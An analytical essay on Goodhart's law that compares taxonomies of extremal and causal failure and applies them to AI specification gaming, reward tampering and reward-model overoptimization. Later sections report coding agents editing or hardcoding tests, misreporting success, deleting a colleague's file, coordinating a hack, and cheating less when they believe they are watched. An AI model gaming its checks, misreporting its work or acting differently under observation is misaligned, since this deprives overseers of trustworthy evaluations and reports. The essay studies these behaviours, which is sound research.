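The two assumptions match the two categories of failure fairly well. Someone who doesn't know the causal function within the observed range is exposed to causal failure, like the employer who cannot tell whether raising marks would do anything. Someone who knows the function within that range but has no reason to think it holds beyond it is exposed to extremal failure. A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. The match is good evidence that the distinction is real, because Christiansen and colleagues were working on prediction, not Goodhart's law.

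Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, make the same distinction. Their "causal extrapolation" means inferring from observations what would happen under an intervention. Plain extrapolation means going outside the range of the data, and they stress that the two mostly do not coincide. In their main example, doctors give a treatment T, and measured background factors W affect both the treatment and the outcome. If the causal model is right, averaging over W gives the dose-response curve, which is the expected outcome when someone sets the dose. But without further assumptions about the curve's shape, the data determine it only at doses that patients have received.

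They propose assuming that the curve is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, the slope outside stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside. Stricter versions apply the same limit to the rate at which the slope changes, or to a higher derivative. Each version gives an upper and a lower bound on the curve beyond the data.

In the turbine example, much depends on which version is chosen. The operator has data for wind speeds from 5 to 8, and the true profit at a wind speed of 15 is 82.5.

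| What stays within its observed limits | Bounds on profit at a wind speed of 15 |
|---|---|
| The slope | 113 to 129 |
| The rate of change of the slope | 89 to 98 |
| The third derivative | exactly 82.5 |

The first two assumptions are false for this curve, so both sets of bounds miss the true value. The third is true, and it determines the value exactly because the third derivative of a cubic is constant. The operator cannot work out which assumption to make from the records of days between 5 and 8. None of the assumptions allows for a safety brake that cuts profit to zero at 25, since a curve with a sudden drop is not smooth.

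More data of the same kind would not solve the problem either. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, proves this more generally. If the policy that produced the data never took some action in some situation, more samples from that policy cannot reveal the action's effect there. Learning that effect requires either an assumption about how effects carry over or an intervention that tries the action. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) says there is "no general strategy" for a lack of observed cases, and suggests predicting a few steps ahead, as far as the data reach, and judging the trend from there.

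Some recent results need weaker assumptions. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) requires only that candidate functions which agree on the data also agree at the one value of interest. This still restricts the candidates. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews several other guarantees for unseen interventions, and each depends on a specific structure, such as additive effects or interventions that act linearly.

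Knowledge of the function can sometimes make up for missing experiments. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) shows that experiments that set one variable at a time do not generally determine what happens when all the variables are set together, but they do if the effects on the outcome add up and each variable covers the same range of values in every experiment. What we can learn about causes may therefore depend on what we assume about functions, even though structure and function are separate parts of a model.

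### Redrawing one error as the other

The main objection to the scheme is that anyone can turn a functional error into a structural one, or the reverse, by drawing the graph differently.

The operator's mistake about the same turbine can count as either kind of error, depending on whether the graph includes the brake. On a graph with only wind and profit, the operator has the right arrow but the wrong function, because profit drops to zero at a wind speed of 25. A fuller graph adds a variable for the brake, which is 0 below that speed and 1 above it. Wind affects the brake, and the brake affects profit. Compared with this graph, the operator left out a variable and two arrows, which is a structural error.

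Rabel and Runge (2025), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, point out that when a variable stops having an effect in part of its range, one can always define a new variable that takes one value in that part and another value elsewhere. A saturating link is such a case, so its flat part can be treated as a switch that the decision-maker left out.

The cause of a gradual bend can also be drawn as its own variable. The turbine's profit curve bends because of wear, so if wear is added to the graph, an operator who used a straight line has left out the path from wind through wear to profit. According to *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026), a paper on finding causal effects by measuring further variables, replacing an arrow with a path through a new variable puts no new restrictions on the distribution of the original variables. The data on wind and profit therefore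 cannot show whether to draw the extra variable.

The conversion also works in the other direction. If job performance does not depend on marks, we can write

G = X + B + 0 × M

An employer who believes that each mark adds half a point of job performance has used a coefficient of 0.5 where it should be 0, which sounds like an error in the function. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (Rabel, Günther and colleagues, 2024) defines the arrows by the functions, so that one variable has an arrow to another exactly when the function for the second varies with the first. On this definition, the graph summarizes the functions and adds no information.

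Writers on Goodhart's law switch between the two descriptions without meaning to, so these conversions are more than a formal trick. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a regulator who ignores an additional cause X of the metric or the goal. They write that if X "contains some nonlinearity, it is a regime change", which makes the failure extremal, even though one might expect an ignored cause to count as an error about the graph. They add that their earlier examples of extremal failure are of the same types. Wadlow's pituitary disorder was an ignored cause of this kind.

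Shovelain and Bagiński's post has a similar problem, because it lists the health effects of alcohol under functional errors. People once thought light drinking was healthier than abstaining, but the apparent benefit largely disappeared when researchers accounted for the many abstainers with a history of alcohol abuse. The curve was wrong because the graph left out this history, a common cause of abstaining and poor health. By the post's rule that structure comes before function, this should be a structural error.

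### Does a fixed list of variables settle it?

One could reply that the distinction is definite once everyone agrees on the variables. If the only variables are wind and profit, the brake is part of the function from wind to profit, and the operator has that function wrong. If the variables are marks, understanding and job performance, the graph needs an arrow from marks to job performance if performance depends on marks anywhere in their range, even if the effect falls to zero at high marks. If performance doesn't depend on marks at any value, there should be no arrow.

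This is a good reply to the argument from zero slopes, but people also have to agree on which range of values counts. Rabel and colleagues describe a variable that depends on temperature only above freezing. In winter records, where the temperature stays below freezing, the variable does not respond to it. They distinguish a "descriptive" graph for winter, which leaves out the arrow from temperature to the variable, from a "physical" graph, which keeps the arrow because the summer records show that the mechanism exists. Someone who knows only the winter records and expects no response in July has missed an arrow if we use the physical graph, or extended a flat line too far if we use the descriptive one.

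A saturating link is the reverse case. If all the data come from the flat part of the curve, small changes in the proxy don't affect the goal, just as if the causal graph had no arrow from proxy to goal.

The reply works less well against omitted variables. Researchers can rule them out by assumption. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) explicitly assumes that no hidden context changes how the variables affect one another, much as causal studies often assume that no common cause is missing. Under the stronger form of this assumption, a change in the graph counts as a real change in the mechanism. But a decision-maker whose proxy has just failed usually can't assume that nothing was missing. After the failure, everybody knows about the brake, and it is tempting to add it to the graph and say that the operator should have included it, so functional errors probably look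 structural in hindsight.

Adding the brake to the graph still does not change the profit that follows from a given wind speed. In general, adding variables leaves the expected goal under do(M = m) unchanged, as long as nobody intervenes on them separately. So we can ask whether the decision-maker was wrong about how the goal responds to M within the range of the data, or only outside it. The employer who raises marks is wrong about even the first point added. Whichever graph we draw, the turbine operator is nearly right up to a wind speed of 8 and badly wrong at 26.

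This is close to the distinction in Pfister and Bühlmann, and it seems a safer basis for the two categories than structure and function, though it moves some cases from one category to the other. The alcohol curve was wrong at amounts people commonly drink, so it belongs with the marks. The winter observer was right about every temperature in the records, so that error belongs with the brake, even though it involves a missing arrow.

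It still leaves some choice of variables, because the range of the data depends on what we count as a variable. In Manheim's heavy water example, the cup is well within the range of past experience if the only variable is the amount of water, but far outside it if the share of heavy water is also a variable.

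## Extremal failure as a flawed objective, causal failure as tampering with the measure

In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind proposed a third way to distinguish the two failures, based on how people build AI systems. Roughly, extremal failure comes from a badly written objective, and causal failure comes from an agent that tampers with the measure of its own success.

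Krakovna and Kumar started from a scheme by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that sorts AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Vika (2018) announced the scheme on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Specification is the problem of giving a system the right objective. The scheme has three versions of that objective (ideal, design and revealed), and Krakovna and Kumar add two more. A robot that tidies a nursery can illustrate all five.

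| Specification | What it is | The nursery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | A perfect description of what the designer wants | A tidy room, nothing broken, nobody upset |
| Model | The closest approximation the chosen formalism allows | The best possible reward function over the position and condition of every object |
| Design | The objective the designer states | One point for each toy in the box |
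| Implementation | The code that runs, for both agent and environment | A program that counts toys through a camera |
| Revealed | The objective an observer would infer from the behaviour | Whatever the robot turns out to pursue |

Errors can arise between each level and the next. The robot's formalism has no variable for an upset child, so even the best reward function it allows will differ a little from what the parents want. Krakovna and Kumar call this gap regressional. The gap between model and design is extremal, because the designer could have written a better reward function and didn't. The gap between design and implementation is causal, because the running system has flaws that let the agent tamper with its own reward. The last gap, between implementation and revealed, includes robustness problems such as unsafe exploration, and Krakovna and Kumar do not pair it with a Goodhart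 category.

### The boat and the vase

Krakovna and Kumar divide extremal failures into specification gaming and side effects. Their example of gaming is an agent steering a boat in the computer game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible, but it earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to the final result. Shaping makes learning easier but can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

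In the 2019 post's terms, following the course is only a local maximum of the proxy. Suppose a boat that races well hits 30 blocks, one that strays a little hits 28, and one that circles a spot where blocks keep reappearing hits 60. Racing looks like the best strategy if only small changes are tried, because they lower the score. The designers wrote the reward with racing boats in mind, and among those boats the score tracks progress. Krakovna and Kumar therefore class the failure as extremal Goodhart by regime change.

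When a problem involves side effects, the intended behaviour earns the highest possible reward, but so does a lot of unwanted behaviour. The nursery robot gets ten points for ten toys whether or not it knocks over a vase on the way. Krakovna and Kumar class this as extremal Goodhart by model insufficiency.

That seems to stretch the term. The turbine operator's straight line, an example of model insufficiency in the 2018 sense, failed at wind speeds far above those in the records. The clumsy robot gets the same ten points as the careful one, so no limit on the proxy could exclude only the clumsy one. Only the state of the room is unusual. "Extremal" has come to mean any region of outcomes where proxy and goal diverge and a maximiser might end up, even if the proxy score there is ordinary.

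### Rocks, diamonds and the reward function

In a tampering problem, the goal does affect the proxy, but so does something else that the agent can reach. Krakovna and Kumar write U* for the goal and U for the proxy:

U* → U ← W

W is any variable that changes U without involving U*. It could be the parameters of the reward function, the human feedback from which a system learns its reward, the settings of its sensors, or the status of its shutdown button. An agent that sets W raises the proxy without affecting the goal. The teacher who types in a grade does the same, which the 2018 paper calls metric manipulation.

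Their example is a small grid world called Rocks and Diamonds, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its designers want diamonds in a goal area. At each time step it receives

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

where a and b are each +1 or −1. These two numbers sit on tiles in the grid, and a number changes sign whenever the agent stands on its tile. At the start they are wrong, with a = −1 and b = +1, so the agent earns reward for rocks. If it visits another tile, where the user is, the user corrects them to a = +1 and b = −1. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the number tiles.

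An agent that visits the user and then delivers one diamond gets 1 per time step. An agent that avoids the user and steps once on the diamond tile has both numbers at +1. If it delivers one diamond and one rock, it gets 2 per time step, while the reward function the designers intended would give 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that simply maximises observed reward will therefore tamper. (Krakovna and Kumar take the goal to be the number of diamonds delivered, and by that count the tampering does no damage here, since the diamond arrives either way. The loss appears only if the designers mind the rocks.)

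Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove the incentive. The agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from changing a later one. There are two versions of this agent. One foresees how a correction would alter its later behaviour, so it avoids the user, protects its faulty reward function and keeps collecting rocks. The other plans as if its present objective will govern all its future actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

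Neither version would help the boat. Its reward function is intact and gives reward for green blocks, so an agent that respects it will still go in circles. This is good evidence that the two problems differ in practice, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude the mere "gaming" of a reward function from reward tampering.

### Where the measure ends and the task begins

However, the graph alone does not separate the two kinds of failure. A boat can reach more blocks by progressing around the course, but also by circling without making progress. This case also fits U* → U ← W, with circling as W. Under Garrabrant's 2017 definition, the boat could count as a causal failure, since the agent raised the score by a route that bypasses the goal. To exclude it, Krakovna and Kumar must also require that W be part of the measurement machinery rather than the task.

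Everitt and colleagues concede that their definition of tampering depends on the designers' assumptions and on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function. One therefore can't tell from a standard description of states, actions and rewards whether tampering occurred. If the number tiles are interpreted as ordinary squares that alter the value of rocks and diamonds, stepping on one is a clever move in the game rather than tampering.

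Krakovna and colleagues drew the boundary differently in 2020. They list avoiding reward tampering among the challenges in solving specification gaming, which makes tampering part of gaming, whereas the 2019 post put the two in separate gaps. They also describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it. The agent left the reward code alone but corrupted the human feedback, which the 2019 post lists as one of the things W could be. In a hypothetical example, a system that gives traffic directions could satisfy its users' preferences or nudge users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between the two.

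Krakovna and Kumar are not sure that the model specification in their mapping separates regressional from extremal failure, because a poorly chosen formalism could depart systematically from the ideal and so produce extremal effects. They also don't know where to put adversarial Goodhart. An adversary can exploit any difference between goal and proxy, so adversarial Goodhart could occur anywhere between the ideal specification and the implementation.

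### Selection and control

Krakovna and Kumar connect their mapping to a distinction that Abram Demski drew in 2019 in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try any option in its search space, gets direct feedback on each, and needs only its final choice to be good. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries one candidate after another and gradually finds better ones. A control process follows a single path, so it cannot test an option without acting on it. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot try several routes and keep the best, and each turn limits the turns it can make next.

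According to Krakovna and Kumar, regressional and extremal Goodhart matter more for selection, and causal Goodhart matters more for control. A selection process produces the design specification, so a flawed objective is a problem with selection. A control process produces the revealed specification, so tampering is a problem with control.

Demski does not claim that the distinction between selection and control is sharp. A chess program playing a real game is a controller, because it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones, which is selection. Demski also counts a gambler playing several slot machines with fixed odds as a controller, because the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every pull, even though one pull does not affect the next. The best definition Demski considers is that only the end result matters in selection, while each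 outcome matters as it comes in control. Evolution doesn't fit this definition, because it is selection but works on creatures that are living their lives. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing the same system, and admits to being "still somewhat confused".

If extremal and causal Goodhart are two ways of analysing one system, the category tampering falls into may depend on the analysis. Training an agent by trial and error in Rocks and Diamonds amounts to a search among policies (rules for choosing actions) that favours those with high reward. If we drew policies at random and kept the one with the highest reward, it would be one that steps on the diamond tile. The search did nothing to raise that policy's reward, so under Garrabrant's sampling test the failure is extremal. During a single run, however, the policy changes its own reward function,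 so the failure is causal. The same distinction applies to the employer who hired pupils with typed-in marks. This may be why Demski and Garrabrant could not decide which of the two categories tampering belongs to. Krakovna and Kumar's answer is right for a single run but not for training.

Manheim illustrated the distinction between selection and control with a rocket. Engineers first choose a design using mathematical models and simulations, then build and test rockets, then launch one and steer it. The first stage is selection, and its typical failures are regressional or extremal. For example, a search for the most fuel-efficient route might find one that swings around the sun, where the heat would kill the astronauts. Steering is control, while testing is supposed to be selection, but test launches leave debris in space that makes later tests more likely to end in a collision.

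Suppose two rocket designs would each succeed in 90% of launches without debris, and each launch adds one percentage point to the chance that debris destroys a later rocket. If engineers test the first design 20 times and then the second 20 times, they should expect success rates of about 81% and 63%, and would prefer the first design only because they tested it first.

Manheim classes the debris as causal Goodhart. It fits the second sense, in which an action disturbs a relationship that used to hold, because nobody raised a success rate by means other than improving reliability. Manheim adds that causal changes create regime changes, and that a control system that meets an unexpected one keeps optimising with a model that no longer applies. Regime change is a kind of extremal failure, so by Manheim's account a causal failure can cause an extremal one.

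Demski replied that it might make most sense to apply Goodhart's law only to selection, perhaps with an exception for causal failure. Selection has an explicit score that can be compared with what people wanted. A controller need not contain an explicit goal, and observers have to infer one from its behavior, so it's unclear what would count as the proxy. Demski had also never been quite comfortable classifying wireheading, an older name for reward tampering, as any of the four types.

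Demski qualified the exception by suggesting that causal failure affects selection only when the selection serves to implement a controller, and that it is then a kind of error in the controller's model. For example, a chess program's search cannot disturb the board, but if the program had a wrong model of how the board responds to moves, the search would pick a bad move and the damage would come when the program played it. The debris example is compatible with this suggestion, since a test launch already acts on the world rather than just examining an option.

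Demski said that all of this was vague and that he only weakly endorsed it, and Manheim strongly agreed that it was vague. Demski then withdrew part of it, saying that the categories may apply to controllers after all, but in a more complicated way. On this later view, wireheading makes sense only when the agent has partial access to the true goal and cuts off that access.

### Coding agents that change their tests

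In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He wrote that most AI systems did not act in an environment where it would be a problem, and that those that did could easily avoid it. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim argued that causal mistakes by AI agents were a harder problem than people appreciated. Language models that write software have since provided many examples. Developers judge a coding agent's work by running tests on it, and the agent can often edit those tests. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, points out that a common type of benchmark runs its tests directly on the files the agent leaves behind.

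METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 and other models sometimes changed the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of the answers used to check their work. On a broad set of METR's software tasks, o3 did this kind of thing in 0.7% of runs. On a set of AI research tasks the rate was roughly 30%, more than 43 times as high, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR thinks this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks, though these were also harder and used different software around the model. The access explanation fits Krakovna and Kumar's graph well, since an agent can set W only if it can reach it.

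The best test of the line between tampering and gaming is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, for instance by changing one expected answer. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating. When a single expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of short self-contained problems.

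Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that gave the wrong answers the tests expected, for example by recognising the test cases. On one version of the software-project tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mix of methods. Zhong and colleagues then made the tests read-only. This stopped the editing, so it worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still tailor their code to the tests. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but somewhat lowered honest performance on the original tasks.

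Removing the agent's access to the measure stops it from editing the tests but not from tailoring code to them, much as Krakovna and Kumar would predict. But both are ways to pass the tests without writing good code, so Garrabrant's 2017 definition makes both causal. His sampling test also classes both as causal, because in ordinary programming, a program that passes sensible tests is probably decent if nobody has edited the tests or tailored the code to them.

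Other researchers sort the behaviour in much the same way without mentioning Goodhart. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, has separate headings for tampering with the evaluation software, tampering with whatever decides which answers are correct, and overfitting to visible tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark that makes it easy to edit the tests or hardcode the answers. It checks for cheating with edit detection, extra hidden tests and a language model as judge. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly. The judge detected cheating well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little to detection.

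*SpecBench* (2026) measures failures that don't require tampering. Agents build large programs with access to tests of individual features, while hidden tests check combinations of features. The benchmark measures the gap between the two pass rates. At the 90th percentile, this gap grows by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length. The paper calls it a "reward hacking gap", but an honest agent that is bad at combining features would also produce one. In both cases the visible tests are no longer a good proxy for the specification, and this failure belongs in the gap between model and design. Garrabrant's post classifies many cases of overfitting as extremal.

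### Why the cheating shows up on hard tasks

As tasks get harder, cheats make up a larger share of an agent's passes, which can make a causal failure look extremal. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly whenever it can, and passes one in five of the remaining tasks by cheating. On easy tasks, where it can solve 90%, it passes 92%, and about 2% of its passes are cheats. That share rises to about 17% on tasks where it can solve half, and to 64% where it can solve only a tenth. On the impossible tasks that Zhong and colleagues built, every pass is a cheat. An evaluator who had checked only easy tasks would find that a pass is much weaker evidence of an honest solution on harder ones, even though the agent's tendency to cheat hasn't changed.

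Real evaluations are at least consistent with this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or longer. In June METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon (the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, when it discarded those runs. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

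Published cheating rates usually mix several of Krakovna and Kumar's gaps, so they are weak evidence of how common tampering is. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden string of characters. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. But the behaviour included searching the internet for solutions, which raises a score without tampering with the measure.

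The security company Gray Swan published newer figures in December 2026, from 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, but it also counts cases like that of an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted a large file another team was using. This agent's failure is like that of the robot with the vase, and Krakovna and Kumar would call it extremal.

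Tampering also happens outside evaluations. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

### Causal, adversarial or both

In Krakovna and Kumar's wording, adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that exploits the proxy to achieve a different goal. An agent that edits a test because it wants the test to pass doesn't obviously qualify, since passing is the proxy its developers rewarded. It would qualify if it edited the test so that its developers would trust it with something else.

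Knowing that the developers would object isn't enough by itself, because an agent can know that a user wants working code and still have no aim beyond a high score. METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which didn't know what a race was and so could not have known that it was gaming one. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating matched what users wanted. AISI found that newer models also gave mixed answers, describing their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

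An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI tests the agent's goal more directly. According to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying, while the company's leaders value honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a file and faced a task that required editing it. A late training version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It followed the grader rather than the leaders, which suggests that the score was close to being its goal. By Krakovna and Kumar's definition, its cheating would then be causal but not adversarial.

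From the developers' side, the same behaviour looks more adversarial. In Garrabrant's example of adversarial Goodhart, people learn which metric somebody uses to choose between them and then game it, and he doesn't ask whether they care about the metric for its own sake. By that looser standard, most of the coding cases are both causal and adversarial, because "causal" describes how the score was raised and "adversarial" means that another agent raised it. The clearest case of both is probably the OpenAI agents that, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), coordinated a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days.

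Behaviour that changes under observation would be a better sign of an adversary than cheating is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it, and it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the model may have read the line as a hint to behave well. But if it cheats less because it thinks somebody is checking, the measured rate of cheating is a proxy that the agent can influence, and a low rate in a test would be weak evidence about what the agent does elsewhere.

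## Sorting failures by how goal and proxy diverge, without a causal model

Each method described so far for separating extremal from causal failure depends on something an observer may not know: whether anybody intervened, which causal graph is right, or where the measurement system ends and the task begins. Some researchers set these questions aside and instead increase the optimisation pressure step by step, record the proxy and the goal at each step, and examine how the two diverge.

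Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the founding experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person will prefer and then use as a proxy for human judgement. Plotting the goal against the proxy would normally require people to judge an enormous number of answers, so they instead defined the goal as the score of one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies.

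They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the experimenter repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that its answers score higher.

Their measure of optimisation pressure is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the optimised system answers exactly as the original model did. For best-of-n they use

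KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so 1,000 samples give a KL of about 5.9 and 60,000 give about 10. (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats this formula as an upper bound.) With d for the square root of the KL, and R for the average gold score relative to the original model, these curves fit the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, and setting their derivatives to zero gives the turning points.

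| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The gold score peaks at | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| The whole gain is gone at | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

For best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, at 1.25 above its starting value. Halving β doubles the height of the peak, but reaching it would then take about 200 billion samples, so an experimenter would only see the curve rise.

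Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. There is less reason to trust the formula for reinforcement learning, which has an infinite slope at zero and so is probably wrong near that point.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold score by the same amount, and also to lower it by the same amount, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, perhaps because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

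### Reading α and β as kinds of failure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton connect their constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, with both the gold score and the noise normally distributed. The expected gold score then rises linearly with the proxy, as job performance did with marks in the pupil model. The best of n marks lies roughly √2 × d standard deviations above the average. Because marks and job performance have a correlation of 0.5, the chosen pupil's expected job performance is about 0.7d standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.4d for a perfect proxy. Regressional failure therefore keeps the relationship linear but lowers its slope, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton measure it by how far α falls short of the slope of the proxy score.

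They attribute the bend, and therefore β, mostly to extremal failure. As optimization pressure grows, the chosen answers look less and less like the ones the proxy was trained on. They interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as a sign that these proxies are more robust to this shift.

They suggest that causal failure is "a generalization of regressional Goodhart". A feature of an answer, such as its length, may correlate with quality only because the two share a cause. Optimizing a proxy that rewards the feature then produces more of it without improving the answers. They expect this to look like regressional failure in their data, which seems right. If half of every gain in the proxy score comes from a feature that doesn't improve quality, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy. Noise with the same variance as the goal would have the same effect.

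But best-of-n is pure selection, which rules out causal failure under both Garrabrant's sampling test and Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton write that "selecting on the feature does not increase the gold score", but it usually does when the feature and the gold score share a common cause. The employer who selects a pupil with a mark of 4 can expect a job performance of 2, because the mark is evidence of understanding. Selection gains nothing only when the common cause is the same for every candidate, as when all the applicants understand the subject equally well and the top mark is luck. Something like this could happen in best-of-n, where all the candidates answer the same prompt, because a feature may track quality from one prompt to the next but not among answers to a single prompt. In that case the feature is just noise when choosing among the answers, and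 "regressional" already covers the failure.

Causal failure in Garrabrant's sense is more likely in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, because training changes how the model produces answers. A model could learn to add a rewarded feature to answers that would otherwise lack it. If this had happened on a large scale, reinforcement learning should have produced a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score. It did at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score, so the experiment shows no clear sign of a separate causal failure.

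Gao, Schulman and Hilton left out adversarial failure because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold once models could. That warning is more pressing now that some coding agents edit their own tests.

### Later measurements of the curve

Increasing selection on an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the goal rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks every answer correctly, so even strong selection on it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out when the goal rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

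The rise and fall recurs with other proxies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In a run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

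Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found such failures rare in real best-of-n data. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model across mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and every failure was in programming. But the data had only 32 answers per prompt, so a fall that begins at 1,000 samples would not have shown up.

Ordinary accuracy figures are a poor guide to this risk. When best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest proxy score from 64 samples, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of all possible answers ranked by that score. A defect there can ruin the result while barely affecting the overall correlation. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse with more samples only if average quality falls somewhere as the proxy rank rises.

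How high the peak can go depends on how much the proxy has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of labelled comparisons, C, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

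√(the smaller of KL and log C)

The KL part explains why the gold score at first rises in proportion to d. The best of n normally distributed values is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and log n is close to the KL. The other part limits the gain no matter how strong the optimisation is, because C comparisons carry limited information about which answers are good. If the peak were exactly proportional to √log C, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. A curve of this form fits the measured peaks well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but log C without the square root fits almost as well, at 0.990.

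This makes it harder to read the curve as a record of extremal failure. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the gain stops because the proxy provides no further information, without any change of regime or unfamiliar answers. A developer who keeps optimising after that point risks making answers worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also made a prediction that could help to separate the two constants. Suppose that developers train a new reward model on fresh answers k times during reinforcement learning, instead of relying on one throughout. If α and β stay the same each time, the final gold score rises by

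β × d × log k

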